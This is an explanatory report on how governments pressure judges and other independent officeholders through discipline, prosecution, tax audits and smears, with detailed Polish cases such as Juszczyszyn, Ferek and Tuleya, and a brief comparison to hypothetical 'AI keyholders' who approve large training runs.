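# Disciplinary proceedings, prosecution and intimidation of individual independent officeholders

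## Independent officeholders and the means of putting pressure on them

An independent officeholder is someone whose decisions the government may not lawfully direct, such as a judge, a central banker or a chief statistician. The law usually makes such people hard to dismiss, but a government that dislikes their decisions can still put pressure on them personally. It can open a disciplinary case, bring a criminal charge, send in tax inspectors or give a damaging story to a friendly newspaper. Poland, Hungary and Turkey have a long record of such pressure, most of it on judges.

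An AI keyholder would be a publicly known person whose approval the operator of a large computing cluster needs before taking a protected action, such as starting a very large training run. Keyholders would usually give approval with a cryptographic key, and an action might require a set number of them to approve. Judges are the closest well-documented comparison, because they too are named individuals who can stop something a powerful party wants, and courts and international bodies have recorded in detail what governments did to them.

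### What makes an office independent

Judges are the clearest example of these guarantees. *Judges* (2010), a recommendation to member states from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, recommends that a state end a permanent appointment only for a serious disciplinary or criminal breach, or when the judge can no longer do the job. It also recommends that the law fix judges' pay and protect it against cuts aimed at judges in particular. Nobody may tell a judge how to decide a case, not even a senior judge, who can only correct the ruling afterwards on appeal.

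Such recommendations do not bind governments, but national constitutions often contain similar rules. Under *The Constitution of the Republic of Poland* (1997), judges answer only to the constitution and statutes, and their pay must match the dignity of the office. Only a court judgment can remove, suspend or transfer a judge against his or her will. Central bank governors in the European Union have comparable protection. The EU treaties forbid governments to instruct them and allow their dismissal only on very narrow grounds.

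These rules bar the direct means of pressure, which are dismissal, pay cuts and orders. They do not stop anyone from filing a complaint against an officeholder, and they should not. The Consultative Council of European Judges, or CCJE (2024), which advises the Council of Europe, argued that a society that gives judges such wide powers must be able to hold them to account, and even remove them for grave misconduct. Corruption is the clearest example. In *Independence of judges and lawyers*, his report as the United Nations' special rapporteur on that subject, García-Sayán (2020) also listed persistent failure to do the work and habitual drunkenness. A judge who drives drunk while off duty should face the same criminal law as any other driver.

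A state needs disciplinary officers (who investigate and charge judges), prosecutors and tax inspectors with power over independent officeholders. But the paperwork in a case against a judge can look the same whether the judge is corrupt or merely inconvenient.

### Non-liability and inviolability

Immunity is the traditional safeguard against misuse of these powers. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of constitutional lawyers, distinguishes two forms of it in its *Report on the Scope and Lifting of Parliamentary Immunities* (2014). The report is about members of parliament, but the distinction applies to judges too.

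Non-liability means that nobody can punish an official for decisions taken in office. For members of parliament, it dates to the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which barred the courts from questioning what members said in debate, and it is often absolute. Judges tend to have weaker protection. Under the Council of Europe recommendation, the way a judge interprets the law or weighs the evidence should not lead to criminal liability, except in cases of malice. That exception leaves room for abuse. Ukraine's criminal code made a "knowingly unjust" ruling punishable by up to five years in prison, and a Council of Europe review of the rules on judges' liability records that European governments had objected to prosecutors' overuse of the article. Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down the article in June 2020, partly because its wording was so vague that officials could use it to influence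 judges.

Inviolability means that nobody can charge or arrest an official until a named body consents. Under Article 181 of the Polish constitution, for example, a prosecutor must get a court's permission before charging a judge with any crime. Police may detain a judge without that permission only if they catch the judge committing an offence and the case requires detention. The president of the local court can then order the judge's release.

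Inviolability is the more controversial form because it covers ordinary crimes as well as official acts. The Venice Commission noted that it can shield corrupt politicians as well as honest ones, and has advised that judges need protection only for their official acts. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal defended judicial immunity in *Procedure for Derogation of Judicial Immunity* (2007), reasoning that mature democracies can manage without it but that it matters a great deal where the separation of powers has not yet settled. The case concerned a new law that gave courts 24 hours to decide whether to lift a judge's immunity over a serious crime. The tribunal found this too short to examine the evidence properly.

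The protection also depends on the body that gives consent. García-Sayán found that in some countries a judicial council or similar authority decides, while in others, including Hungary, the head of state or parliament does. In Poland the decision passed in 2018 to a new Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court. Neither kind of immunity protects against hostile newspaper coverage, and both offer little protection against a tax audit that never leads to a charge.

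### Four means of pressure

A disciplinary charge accuses the officeholder of breaking the rules of the profession and can lead to penalties up to dismissal. A criminal case adds the threat of prison. In a financial investigation, a tax office or anti-corruption agency examines the person's declarations, bank accounts and sometimes family, and the investigation can continue for a long time without any accusation. In a smear campaign, which requires no official procedure, newspapers, broadcasters or anonymous accounts publish material meant to discredit a named person instead of responding to that person's decisions or statements.

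All four means of pressure do damage even when they fail. A disciplinary case takes up the judge's time with written replies and hearings, and the judge can be suspended from work. García-Sayán reported that some cases are kept pending for years to keep up the pressure. A criminal case brings lawyers' bills and damages the judge's reputation early on. The Constitutional Tribunal took the view that merely filing a request to lift a judge's immunity lowers the judge's standing, and makes the judge less ready to be firm even if the request later proves groundless. A financial investigation brings accountants' fees and many evenings spent going through old receipts, and it can also draw in the judge's spouse. A smear mostly damages reputation, and a judge is badly placed to reply because professional standards call for restraint towards the media.

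Governments can also combine these means of pressure. Waldemar Żurek, a judge in Kraków, publicly criticised the Polish government's court reforms. Until 2018 he was also the spokesman for the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes judges for appointment. Grabowska-Moroz (2024) recounts in *Żurek v Poland* that the anti-corruption bureau reviewed his financial declaration, collected his bank data and visited his accountant, while the tax authorities ran their own audit. The justice minister ordered an inquiry into his work based on an anonymous letter, and a new court president dismissed him as the Kraków court's spokesman. He also faced five sets of disciplinary proceedings. None of this led to a final decision against him as a judge. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that these were neutral measures which applied to all judges. In June 2022 the court rejected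 that argument and found that the measures formed a strategy to intimidate him.

### Telling pressure from accountability

The government's defence in the Żurek case had some plausibility, since tax offices do audit people, including judges. García-Sayán uses the term "disguised sanction" for a measure that harms a judge's professional life and whose real aim is to intimidate or interfere. The harm is easy to see, but officials seldom write down their aim, so an outside observer has to infer it, and five signs help in doing so.

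1. The charge concerns the content of a decision. International standards come close to ruling this out: appeal courts correct legal mistakes, and discipline is for bad faith, intent to help or harm a party, or gross negligence. A prosecutor who says that a judge sold a ruling has a proper case if there is evidence of the sale. A prosecutor whose only exhibit is the ruling has very little.

2. The charge follows soon after that decision. Taken alone this is weak evidence. A judge who hears political cases every month always has a recent one, and real misconduct also tends to surface soon after it happens. Timing means more when the alleged conduct is old and the authorities knew about it all along.

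3. Comparable conduct by loyal officials goes unpunished. Vague offences make this easy. García-Sayán gives the examples of "laziness" and "lack of punctuality" in Ghana, and in Poland "offending judicial dignity", a charge that reaches even retired judges. Any large courthouse will have someone who is guilty of lateness this morning. The difficulty is proof, because a charge leaves a record and a decision not to charge often leaves none.

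4. The accuser controls the tribunal. The CCJE wants one body to investigate and another to decide, with no minister on the deciding body. In *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* (2013) the European Court of Human Rights faulted a disciplinary council on which both the justice minister and the prosecutor general sat. A formal power of appointment tells us less. García-Sayán lists Sweden beside Poland and Turkey among the countries where the executive appoints the members of the disciplinary authority, and few people worry about Swedish judges.

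5. The sanction begins before the verdict. Suspension can be right when a judge faces credible allegations of something serious, since the public should not have to appear before a judge who may be taking bribes. It becomes suspicious when it takes the judge off a sensitive case, or when it lasts so long that it amounts to dismissal. It also matters whether the judge keeps full pay and whether an independent court can end the suspension.

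In a hypothetical case, a judge overturns a government ban on a demonstration. Eight days later, a disciplinary officer chosen by the justice minister charges her with offending the dignity of her office, and the charge quotes two paragraphs of her ruling. A colleague who used the same legal reasoning a year earlier, in a case the government won, faced no disciplinary action. The minister also chose the panel that will hear her case, and its chair suspends her on half pay that afternoon without setting a hearing date. All five signs are present. She may well win, but she will still have lost a year or more of work.

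A second invented judge rules in favour of a property developer. Three weeks later, police investigating the developer for other reasons find payments from his company to the judge's brother and messages discussing the price. Prosecutors ask a court whose members are chosen without ministers' involvement to lift the judge's immunity. The court hears the judge, agrees to the request, and suspends him on full pay with a review every three months. The same prosecutors have charged two other judges with bribery in recent years, one of them a known friend of the ruling party. The charge rests on the money and would stand even if the judge had ruled against the developer. A crude count of signs of pressure would still include two, the timing and the early suspension, and the judge's lawyer would surely argue that the case is about the ruling.

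Many real cases will be less clear than either of these. A judge may have cheated on a tax return that nobody would have opened if she had ruled differently, which would make her both guilty and a target. The signs can help show why officials opened her return and not her neighbour's, but they cannot settle whether she owes the tax. García-Sayán excludes from his definition any measure that punishes alleged misconduct, even if the procedure broke international standards. His definition seems too narrow when the misconduct is real but the choice of whom to investigate was political.

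### Poland, Hungary and Turkey: who governed when

Governments in many countries use these methods. In *Safeguarding the independence of judicial systems in the face of contemporary challenges*, Satterthwaite (2024), García-Sayán's successor at the United Nations, warned that attacks on independent courts were increasing. Poland, Hungary and Turkey are useful to compare because their political histories differ.

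The national-conservative party Law and Justice governed Poland from November 2015 to December 2023. The justice minister in those years was also the prosecutor general, and from 2017 he replaced court presidents in a judiciary of about 10,000 judges, according to Grabowska-Moroz. A coalition under Donald Tusk then took over, but the president, who can veto laws, was still an ally of Law and Justice, first Andrzej Duda and from August 2025 Karol Nawrocki.

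Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz governed Hungary from 2010 until April 2026, when it lost an election to Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party, which won enough seats to change the constitution. By July, Jaraczewski (2026) was asking in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* whether the new prime minister might break the rule of law while restoring it.

Turkey has had no such change. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party has been in power since November 2002, with Erdoğan as prime minister from 2003 and as president from 2014. The turning point in Turkey was the failed military coup of July 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, according to García-Sayán, the authorities dismissed around 30 per cent of the country's active judges and prosecutors and carried out mass arrests and detentions of judges and prosecutors. Those who came under individual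 pressure after 2016 had therefore just seen a large share of their colleagues removed.

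## Disciplinary cases in Poland: how the system worked and what it did to judges

Polish judges answered to disciplinary courts long before Law and Justice came to power. The party's 2017 laws changed who ran those courts and who brought cases before them, and gave the justice minister a say at almost every stage.

### From inquiry to verdict

A case against an ordinary judge started with the disciplinary officer. The minister appointed this officer and two deputies. Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister at the time, picked three judges for the posts: Piotr Schab as officer, with Michał Lasota and Przemysław Radzik as deputies. (Prosecutors later asked for permission to charge all three over hidden case files, according to TVP Info's *Rzecznik dyscyplinarny sędziów Piotr Schab i jego zastępcy mają usłyszeć zarzuty*.)

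The officer opened an inquiry when he thought that a judge might have committed an offence. At this stage the judge faced no accusation, though the officer could already ask questions. If he thought he had enough evidence, he opened disciplinary proceedings and set out the charges. If he decided to drop the case, the minister could object, according to Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz (2020) in *Disciplinary Proceedings as an Instrument for Breaking the Rule of Law*. The officer then had to continue even if he saw no grounds for it. The minister could object any number of times, and the limitation period did not run during the proceedings, so a judge could in principle stay accused indefinitely. The minister could also appoint a special officer, who could be a prosecutor, for a single case, and the appointment itself counted as opening proceedings. Markiewicz is a judge whom the officers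 had targeted, and parts of the article read like advocacy, but its account of the procedure follows the statute section by section.

An ordinary charge went first to a disciplinary court attached to one of the appeal courts, where three judges heard it. The minister set the number of disciplinary judges in these courts and appointed them. The president of the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber chose which court heard each case.

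Under the statutes quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022), a charge that also alleged an intentional crime skipped this stage and went straight to the Disciplinary Chamber. The disciplinary officer drafted the charge, so he could bring a judge before the Chamber by alleging such a crime, without a prosecutor's agreement. The Chamber also decided all appeals, in panels of two of its judges and a lay judge. A judge whose case had started in the Chamber therefore appealed to other members of the same Chamber.

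The Chamber had its own president, budget and office, and according to Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz it shared little more than a name and address with the rest of the Supreme Court. The reformed National Council of the Judiciary nominated the Chamber's judges, half of whom were former prosecutors. The Senate, the upper house of parliament, elected the lay judges.

The heaviest penalty was dismissal from the profession, and judges could also be transferred to a different court. But a judge could lose work and pay before any penalty was imposed. A court president or the minister could immediately remove a judge from duty for up to a month if the judge had been caught committing a crime, or if the authority of the court or the "important interests of the service" required it. Before the month ran out, a disciplinary court had to either formally suspend the judge or cancel the order. It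 had to tell the judge about the hearing only if it thought this expedient. Suspension came with a compulsory pay cut of 25 to 50 per cent and lasted until the case ended, unless the court lifted it sooner. An appeal did not delay the suspension. The judge got the money back if acquitted or if the case was discontinued.

### What the Muzzle Act added

Until February 2020 the law had two broad disciplinary offences: obvious and gross violations of the law, and acts compromising the dignity of the office. The Muzzle Act kept both and added three more.

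One disciplinary offence covered acts or omissions that "may prevent or significantly obstruct" the working of the courts. The disciplinary officer did not have to show any actual obstruction. A judge who adjourned a case to put a question to the EU Court of Justice was at some risk under this wording, because any adjournment causes delay.

Another covered actions that questioned whether a judge held office, whether the appointment was effective, or whether a constitutional body had authority. A companion provision, the core of the act, barred courts from assessing whether a judge had been lawfully appointed. Many lawyers doubted that the reformed National Council of the Judiciary was independent enough to propose judges, and the EU Court had just told Polish courts how to examine the question. In an opinion cited by the European Court of Human Rights, the Venice Commission and the Council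 of Europe's human rights directorate concluded that the provisions together aimed to nullify the effects of that ruling.

The remaining offence was public activity incompatible with the independence of courts and judges. Normally, that might mean campaigning for a party. Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz read it as a ban on judges speaking publicly against changes to the courts. By then, hundreds of judges were doing so in some form.

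Dismissal or transfer was to be the normal penalty for these new offences. The act also gave the Disciplinary Chamber, instead of the disciplinary courts at the appeal courts, the first decision on lifting a judge's immunity. It let Schab choose local deputies without any say from judges, who until then had put forward the candidates. It required judges to declare which judges' associations they belonged to, and the declarations were to be published online.

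### The government's case for the system

Judges who discipline one another may well go easy on their colleagues, and the government based its argument on this worry. The Disciplinary Chamber of the Polish Supreme Court made the case on its own behalf in *Position of the Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court on Judicial Reform* (June 2019). It argued that the old disciplinary system had needed repair since communism fell in 1989, that earlier attempts at reform had failed, and that people who broke the rules had often escaped proper punishment. Its examples were a judge who steals, a prosecutor who abuses his family for years and a lawyer who drives drunk. It added that Poland had never held to account the judges and prosecutors who had helped the communist state persecute its opponents.

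The Chamber argued that it was independent because its judges could not be removed without a court judgment and took instructions from no one. It added that 17 of the 25 members of the National Council of the Judiciary were judges and that the Council now streamed its meetings online. The government later argued in Strasbourg that the disciplinary officers and the Chamber's judges were not subordinate to the minister, who could not influence their decisions.

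Parts of this argument are sound. Judges who steal should be disciplined, and some outside presence in judicial discipline is a sensible precaution against leniency. The Chamber also handled many cases that did not involve judges. According to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Sąd nad sądem* (2021), only eight of the 28 cases it closed in 2018 concerned judges, and the rest concerned prosecutors and two kinds of practising lawyer.

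The claim of lax discipline may have had some truth, but it is harder to assess because the Chamber offered examples and no figures. It does not explain the Muzzle Act, because the old wording already covered theft and drunk driving, which plainly compromise the dignity of the office. The communist past explains even less by 2019, thirty years after the system fell. Paweł Juszczyszyn, the first judge the Chamber suspended for defying the changes, was born in 1972 and entered the profession in 2001.

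The Disciplinary Chamber's judges could not be removed, but their independence also depended on how they were appointed. The National Council chose them, and parliament had chosen 15 of the 17 judges on that council. In December 2019 the Supreme Court's labour chamber held that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court under EU or Polish law. It based this on a combination of features, none of them decisive alone. The Disciplinary Chamber was new and held powers taken from other courts, and its members were all newcomers with strong ties to the government and parliament, chosen by a council that was not independent of either.

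The best evidence for the government's side comes from Juszczyszyn's own case, which shows that the Chamber's members did not always do what the minister's officers asked.

### Paweł Juszczyszyn

Juszczyszyn was a district court judge in Olsztyn, in northern Poland. In September 2019 the minister seconded him to the regional court above it, where he heard civil appeals.

On 20 November Juszczyszyn heard an appeal in a routine case in which an investment fund was claiming money from a private individual. The reformed National Council had proposed the judge who decided the case in the lower court. On 19 November the EU Court of Justice had set out how national courts should assess the Council's independence. Juszczyszyn ordered the head of the chancellery of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, to send him within a week the lists of people who had endorsed the Council's judicial members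 as candidates, or face a fine. He gave no reasons and cited no legal provision, which his accusers later emphasised.

The Supreme Administrative Court had ordered the disclosure of the lists in June, but the chancellery had still not released them. Maciej Nawacki, the president of Juszczyszyn's district court, was one of the members whose endorsements were in doubt. Ruleoflaw.pl's *Disciplinary Chamber tries to shut Juszczyszyn up by suspending him* (2020) reports that some of the judges who had backed Nawacki's candidacy had later withdrawn their support.

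On 25 November Ziobro ended the secondment without giving a reason. He explained the decision at a press conference the next day, where he spoke of the "anarchisation of the Polish judiciary". Juszczyszyn told reporters the same day that the parties' right to a fair trial mattered more to him than his professional situation, and he appealed to other judges to be brave.

Lasota opened disciplinary proceedings on 28 November, eight days after the order, and brought four charges. The main one was that Juszczyszyn had compromised the dignity of his office by making the order. Lasota also described this as the crime of abuse of power, so the case went straight to the Disciplinary Chamber. Another charge concerned Juszczyszyn's remarks to the press, and the last two concerned allegedly untrue statements in requests to withdraw from a criminal case. On 29 November Nawacki, whose endorsements Juszczyszyn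 had asked to see, removed him from duty for a month.

On 23 December, the Chamber let him go back to work. The panel thought his order was manifestly unjustified, but it doubted that a judge could commit an offence against dignity by getting a decision wrong. It found no evidence for the alleged crime and noted that no prosecutor had acted on it. It also held that a single order had not seriously damaged the authority of the court. The panel does not seem to have been following the minister's instructions.

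The officers appealed and asked for Juszczyszyn to be suspended on half pay. Meanwhile, he kept asking for the lists. He fined the head of the chancellery and travelled to Warsaw to see the documents, but officials there turned him away because Nawacki had not authorised the trip.

Another panel of the same Chamber heard the appeal on 4 February 2020. Juszczyszyn and his lawyers stayed out of the courtroom because they did not accept that the Chamber was a court. Radzik admitted to the panel that he did not know whether Juszczyszyn was guilty. He said that the judge had "declared war on his state" and complained that dozens of judges were behaving in the same way while only one court president had suspended anybody. According to ruleoflaw.pl, he asked for a ruling that would act preventively against both Juszczyszyn and other potential offenders. The site openly sides with the judges, but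 the European Court of Human Rights records similar reasoning from the panel.

The panel suspended Juszczyszyn indefinitely and cut his pay by 40 per cent. It held that only the president could appoint judges and that no court could review his decision. It cited the courtesy that judges owe the president and the "exceptionally bad example for other judges" that Juszczyszyn had set. It also blamed him for delaying the fund's lawsuit. On the same day, Nawacki reassigned all of Juszczyszyn's cases to colleagues, and President Duda signed the Muzzle Act.

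In July 2020 a deputy disciplinary officer added a charge. In October 2015, nearly five years earlier, Juszczyszyn had driven over the speed limit.

### Court orders that changed nothing

Juszczyszyn then brought an employment claim. The case was moved to a district court in Bydgoszcz so that his own colleagues would not decide it. In April 2021 that court ordered the Olsztyn court to let him work while the claim was pending, but he was still not allowed to work. He also applied to all 46 regional courts in the country for an order suspending the effect of the Chamber's decision. The regional court in Olsztyn granted it in May, and he withdrew the other 45 applications. Małgorzata Manowska, the First President of the Supreme Court, had been told to mark the decision as suspended on the court's website. She replied publicly that she had no right, no legal means and no intention to do so. Juszczyszyn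 filed criminal complaints against Manowska and the president of his court for ignoring the orders, but prosecutors refused to investigate.

In December 2021 the Bydgoszcz court ruled for Juszczyszyn. Nawacki's term as president of the judge's own court had expired, so on 20 December Juszczyszyn took the judgment to its vice-president, who lifted the ban on his working. Within hours Ziobro reappointed Nawacki, who restored the ban.

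These court orders show the limits of formal guarantees. Under the constitution, only a court can suspend a judge, and ordinary Polish courts repeatedly found that no proper court had suspended this one. But a judge cannot work without a room, a docket and someone to assign cases. The minister's appointee controlled all of these, and the prosecutors who could have charged the appointee for disobeying the orders answered to the same minister, who was also prosecutor general.

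Adam Roch, a member of the Disciplinary Chamber, lifted the suspension on 23 May 2022. He had also sat on the panel that refused to suspend Juszczyszyn in 2019. Roch did not accept that other courts could undo the Chamber's decisions. On the merits, he found that the charges had never carried a real prospect of dismissal from office, and that more than two years of supposedly temporary suspension came close to removing a judge by other means. The pay cut lapsed as well. Nawacki then put Juszczyszyn on compulsory leave until 19 July, to use up old holiday, and moved him against his will from civil cases to family and juvenile ones.

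### The finding of a hidden purpose

Juszczyszyn had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2020. In October 2022 the court held that Poland had denied him a hearing before an independent tribunal established by law, and had interfered with his private life based on a manifestly unreasonable reading of the law. It also found a violation of Article 18 of the Convention, which forbids states to restrict rights for purposes the Convention does not allow.

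A violation of Article 18 is difficult to prove. Governments often have mixed motives, and under the court's case law the improper one must predominate. The judges must be satisfied of this beyond reasonable doubt, although they may rely on inferences from the circumstances. In this case they were willing to assume that the suspension had a legitimate aim, protecting the rights of litigants, and asked whether another aim outweighed it.

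The court inferred the purpose mainly from the sequence of events. The minister or someone he had appointed took every step in the first nine days. The panel of 4 February 2020 devoted most of its reasoning to the status of judges appointed through the National Council, but either disregarded or failed to address a resolution on that subject that 59 Supreme Court judges had adopted twelve days earlier. While the case was under way, parliament was making what Juszczyszyn had done an express disciplinary offence. The court concluded that the main purpose was to punish him and deter him from examining appointments made through the National Council. It awarded him 30,000 euros.

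Two of the seven judges, Wojtyczek and Paczolay, disagreed on this point. They thought that Juszczyszyn had shown no concrete harm to his private life, and noted that his professional reputation was, if anything, high. They also argued that a state may decide which courts can review a judge's appointment, so an attempt to discourage other courts from doing so is not necessarily sinister. That is a fair point about jurisdiction, but the usual remedy when a judge exceeds his jurisdiction is for a higher court to set the order aside, which is much less severe than suspending him without a time limit. The Chamber's own panel had reasoned similarly in December 2019, when it doubted that an unfounded order could be an offence against dignity.

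He asked the Strasbourg court for 105,037 zlotys in pay lost up to the end of 2021, or roughly 4,600 a month. The court refused, reasoning that he had not earned the money and that the violations had not caused the loss. Three of its judges dissented because they saw a clear causal link between his unlawful suspension and his reduced salary.

### Maciej Ferek

Maciej Ferek, a civil judge at the regional court in Kraków, gave three rulings in July and October 2021, after the Muzzle Act took effect. In them he challenged earlier decisions because a judge appointed through the reformed National Council had taken part. He relied on recent judgments from the European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg. The president of his court, Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, removed him from duty for a month, and in November Radzik brought a charge against him for each ruling.

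On 16 November 2021 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended Ferek indefinitely and halved his pay. The EU Court of Justice had already ordered Poland to stop applying the relevant parts of the Muzzle Act. According to ruleoflaw.pl's *Judge Maciej Ferek returns to adjudication* (2023), nobody told him about the hearing. Jacek Wygoda, one of the judges who suspended him, had sat with Roch two years earlier on the panel that refused to suspend Juszczyszyn. The Muzzle Act may explain the difference, because in the meantime it had made rulings like Ferek's an express offence.

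A court in Rzeszów found in 2022 that the suspension had no legal effect and that Ferek was owed his full salary. He stayed suspended until 28 March 2023, more than sixteen months in all, and was the last of the judges suspended by the Chamber to return. He had left 200 unfinished cases for his colleagues and estimated that he could have dealt with 300 more. Ferek did not recognise the body that reinstated him either. He told the site that he needed that body's decision only so that his court would switch his computer back on, return his office and give him cases.

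### How many cases there were

The available counts measure different things, and several of them cover lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges.

| Measure | Count | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching the Disciplinary Chamber, all legal professions | 161; 268 | 2018; 2019 | Supreme Court, cited by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights |
| Cases the Chamber closed, all legal professions | 28 (8 about judges); 160 | 2018; 2019 | Supreme Court, cited by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights |
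| Cases about permission to prosecute | 58 | 2019 | Supreme Court, cited by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights |
| Disciplinary rulings on judges by the Chamber | 0 | April 2020 to July 2021 | Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights |
| Judges suspended over their rulings and later reinstated | 6 | February 2020 to March 2023 | ruleoflaw.pl |
| Undecided requests to suspend other judges | "at least a dozen or so" | March 2023 | ruleoflaw.pl |

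None of these figures counts inquiries or charges. Inquiries that led nowhere never reached the Chamber. A count of charges would not show how many people were charged, because officers could bring several against one person. Juszczyszyn faced five in all and Ferek three.

Final penalties are also missing, but the table gives some limits on their number. The Chamber cannot have imposed more than eight on judges in 2018, and probably imposed fewer, since some closed cases will have ended in acquittal or concerned something else. It imposed none from April 2020 to July 2021, because the EU Court had ordered it to stop hearing disciplinary cases against judges. The disciplinary courts at the appeal courts may have imposed others during that period.

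The six suspended judges are Juszczyszyn, Ferek, Igor Tuleya, Krzysztof Chmielewski, Piotr Gąciarek and Maciej Rutkiewicz. The list covers only judges who returned after being suspended over rulings, so six is a minimum. It does not include Beata Morawiec, whom the Chamber suspended on half pay when it lifted her immunity in October 2020, as Radio Kraków's *Sędzia Beata Morawiec prezes sądu nie wezwała mnie do zaniechania czynności orzeczniczych* reported. The number is still tiny in a profession of about 10,000. The Helsinki Foundation, whose lawyer represented Juszczyszyn in Strasbourg, had no motive to understate the figures.

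### Whether the process was the punishment

The process clearly hurt the judges on that list more than any verdict. When the Strasbourg court gave judgment, almost three years after the first charges against Juszczyszyn, no tribunal had yet decided whether he had committed a disciplinary offence. He had already been suspended on reduced pay for more than two years and three months. The Chamber itself eventually found that he had faced no realistic risk of dismissal, so the suspension was harsher than any penalty he was likely to receive. Legislators should have been able to foresee this result when they set no time limit on suspension.

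The rule on back pay made matters worse. Suspended judges recovered their withheld pay if they were acquitted or the case was discontinued, but the law did not guarantee repayment to those who were convicted and given a mild penalty. A minor conviction could therefore make a large provisional loss of pay permanent.

The delays had more than one cause, however. The Chamber blamed the EU Court's order of April 2020 for the late registration of Juszczyszyn's case, and it was partly right. The order froze disciplinary trials but left his existing suspension in place, so for a time a measure meant to protect judges also kept him from getting a verdict. But Lasota had brought the charges in November 2019, and the officers did not send the case for trial until February 2021, a year after they had obtained the suspension. In February 2022 a deputy officer finally asked the Chamber to hurry, arguing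 that Juszczyszyn had by then been suspended for over two years.

Judges also prolonged proceedings by refusing to accept the tribunal. Ferek's lawyers asked for changes to the bench so often that the presiding judge complained about it at the final hearing. A judge suspended for doubting whether certain colleagues were properly appointed would have abandoned that objection by pleading before a panel of such colleagues. Maintaining it meant a longer wait for both the judges and the litigants, whose cases had gone to other judges.

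Judges suspended for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a drinking problem, may have faced the same rules and waited just as long for the slow Chamber to decide, but nobody kept a public list of them. The six judges differ in that their suspensions rested on the content of their rulings, and the Chamber and its successor each eventually decided that the suspensions could not stand.

### The Chamber's replacement in 2022

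In July 2021 the EU Court held that the Disciplinary Chamber lacked full guarantees of independence and ordered it to stop hearing immunity cases too. The chamber's members could not agree on whether to obey. One judge, Jan Majchrowski, stopped hearing cases in protest at the orders. Roch did not appear for a hearing against a Supreme Court judge. Others kept hearing cases, and in a written decision two of them compared their situation to the defence of Westerplatte, where a Polish garrison held out against the German attack in September 1939.

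In October 2021, as EU fines of a million euros a day began, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki said he intended to close the Disciplinary Chamber because it had not met the government's expectations. The European Commission noted that Poland then promised, in its plan for EU recovery money, to dismantle the Chamber and give the judges it had ruled against a review of their cases. Wolne Sądy (Free Courts), a foundation of lawyers who defended targeted judges, objected that President Duda's bill left the Chamber's judges in place. Parliament still passed a law, and the Disciplinary Chamber ceased to exist on 15 July 2022. The Chamber of Professional Liability took over its work and files.

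The new Chamber reinstated all of the six suspended judges except Juszczyszyn, who was already back. It also adopted a principle that its predecessor had mostly resisted, ruling in September 2022 that the minister could not suspend a judge for a judicial decision (ruleoflaw.pl, *New Supreme Court chamber strikes at Zbigniew Ziobro*, 2022). In Ferek's case it applied the same reasoning to court presidents. The power of immediate removal existed for judges caught committing a crime or harming the standing of the court, and deciding cases was not a ground for it. In Tuleya's case the new Chamber also acknowledged that proceedings before the old one had breached his right to a fair hearing, and the European Court of Human Rights treated this as sufficient redress for his suspension (*Case of Tuleya v. Poland*).

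That decision came from judges appointed before the changes to the National Council. Other panels were mixed. The panel that reinstated Ferek included a judge appointed under the old rules, one appointed through the reformed Council, and a lay judge who had sat in the Disciplinary Chamber. Ferek's lawyer walked out rather than take part.

The charges against judges remained after the Chamber was replaced. Juszczyszyn's disciplinary case moved to the new body. In March 2023, Radzik was still a deputy disciplinary officer, and requests to suspend other judges were still pending. The new Chamber had scheduled four of these requests for 22 September 2022, including those against Agnieszka Niklas-Bibik of Słupsk and Irena Piotrowska of Katowice. Six months later, both women were still working as judges and did not know whether they would be suspended.

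## Criminal charges and the loss of immunity in Poland and Turkey

A Polish disciplinary court could take away a judge's work and part of their pay, but only a criminal court could imprison them. Before bringing a criminal charge, a prosecutor needed another court to lift the judge's immunity. Turkish law also required consent in advance. Neither safeguard worked as intended, because in Poland the Disciplinary Chamber had taken over the decision, and in Turkey prosecutors relied on an exception to the consent requirement.

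### How a Polish judge loses immunity

Under the statute quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Tuleya v. Poland* (2023), a prosecutor who suspects a judge may take only urgent steps until a disciplinary court agrees to a prosecution. The prosecutor files a request with the evidence, and the court has fourteen days to decide. The judge may read the evidence unless the prosecutor objects and the court agrees to withhold it. The court must hear the judge, the prosecutor and the disciplinary officer if they attend, but it can decide without them. To lift immunity, the court must find a "sufficiently justified suspicion" of an offence. This standard is much lower than proof of guilt, so a judge can lose immunity and later be acquitted.

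If the court consents to a prosecution for an intentional crime, it must also suspend the judge on reduced pay. The prosecutor can then present the charge, but arresting the judge needs separate consent. Parliament tried in 2007 to make consent to prosecution count as consent to arrest, and the Constitutional Tribunal struck that rule down in 2009. The tribunal had already rejected, by nine votes to six, a rule that let prosecutors withhold evidence from the judge without any court reviewing their decision.

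Before the Disciplinary Chamber existed, three appeal court judges, drawn by lot, decided whether to lift another judge's immunity, and the Supreme Court heard appeals. By 2020 a single member of the Chamber made the first decision and three other members heard the appeal. A prosecutor could appeal against a refusal to lift immunity, and a judge could appeal against a decision to lift it.

### Igor Tuleya: the hearing and the first refusal

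Igor Tuleya had tried criminal cases at the Warsaw Regional Court since 2010. Several attracted a lot of press coverage, and politicians commented on his rulings. He also often spoke publicly against the government's changes to the courts.

The case that led to the loss of his immunity began with a dispute in parliament. On 16 December 2016 opposition members blocked the rostrum of the Sejm, partly in protest at planned limits on journalists' work there. The speaker moved the session to the Column Hall for the vote on the 2017 budget. Opposition members claimed that their opponents and parliamentary officials had kept them out of the debate, and that there might not have been a quorum. Prosecutors investigated, then dropped the case in August 2017.

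Four people appealed against that decision, and Tuleya heard the appeal on 18 December 2017. Journalists from two television channels asked to film. Neither the prosecutor nor the members' representatives objected, so Tuleya opened the session to the public and let the cameras in. He then ordered the prosecutors to continue their investigation. Explaining his decision, he quoted from witness statements in the file and remarked that some members of the governing majority might have given false testimony.

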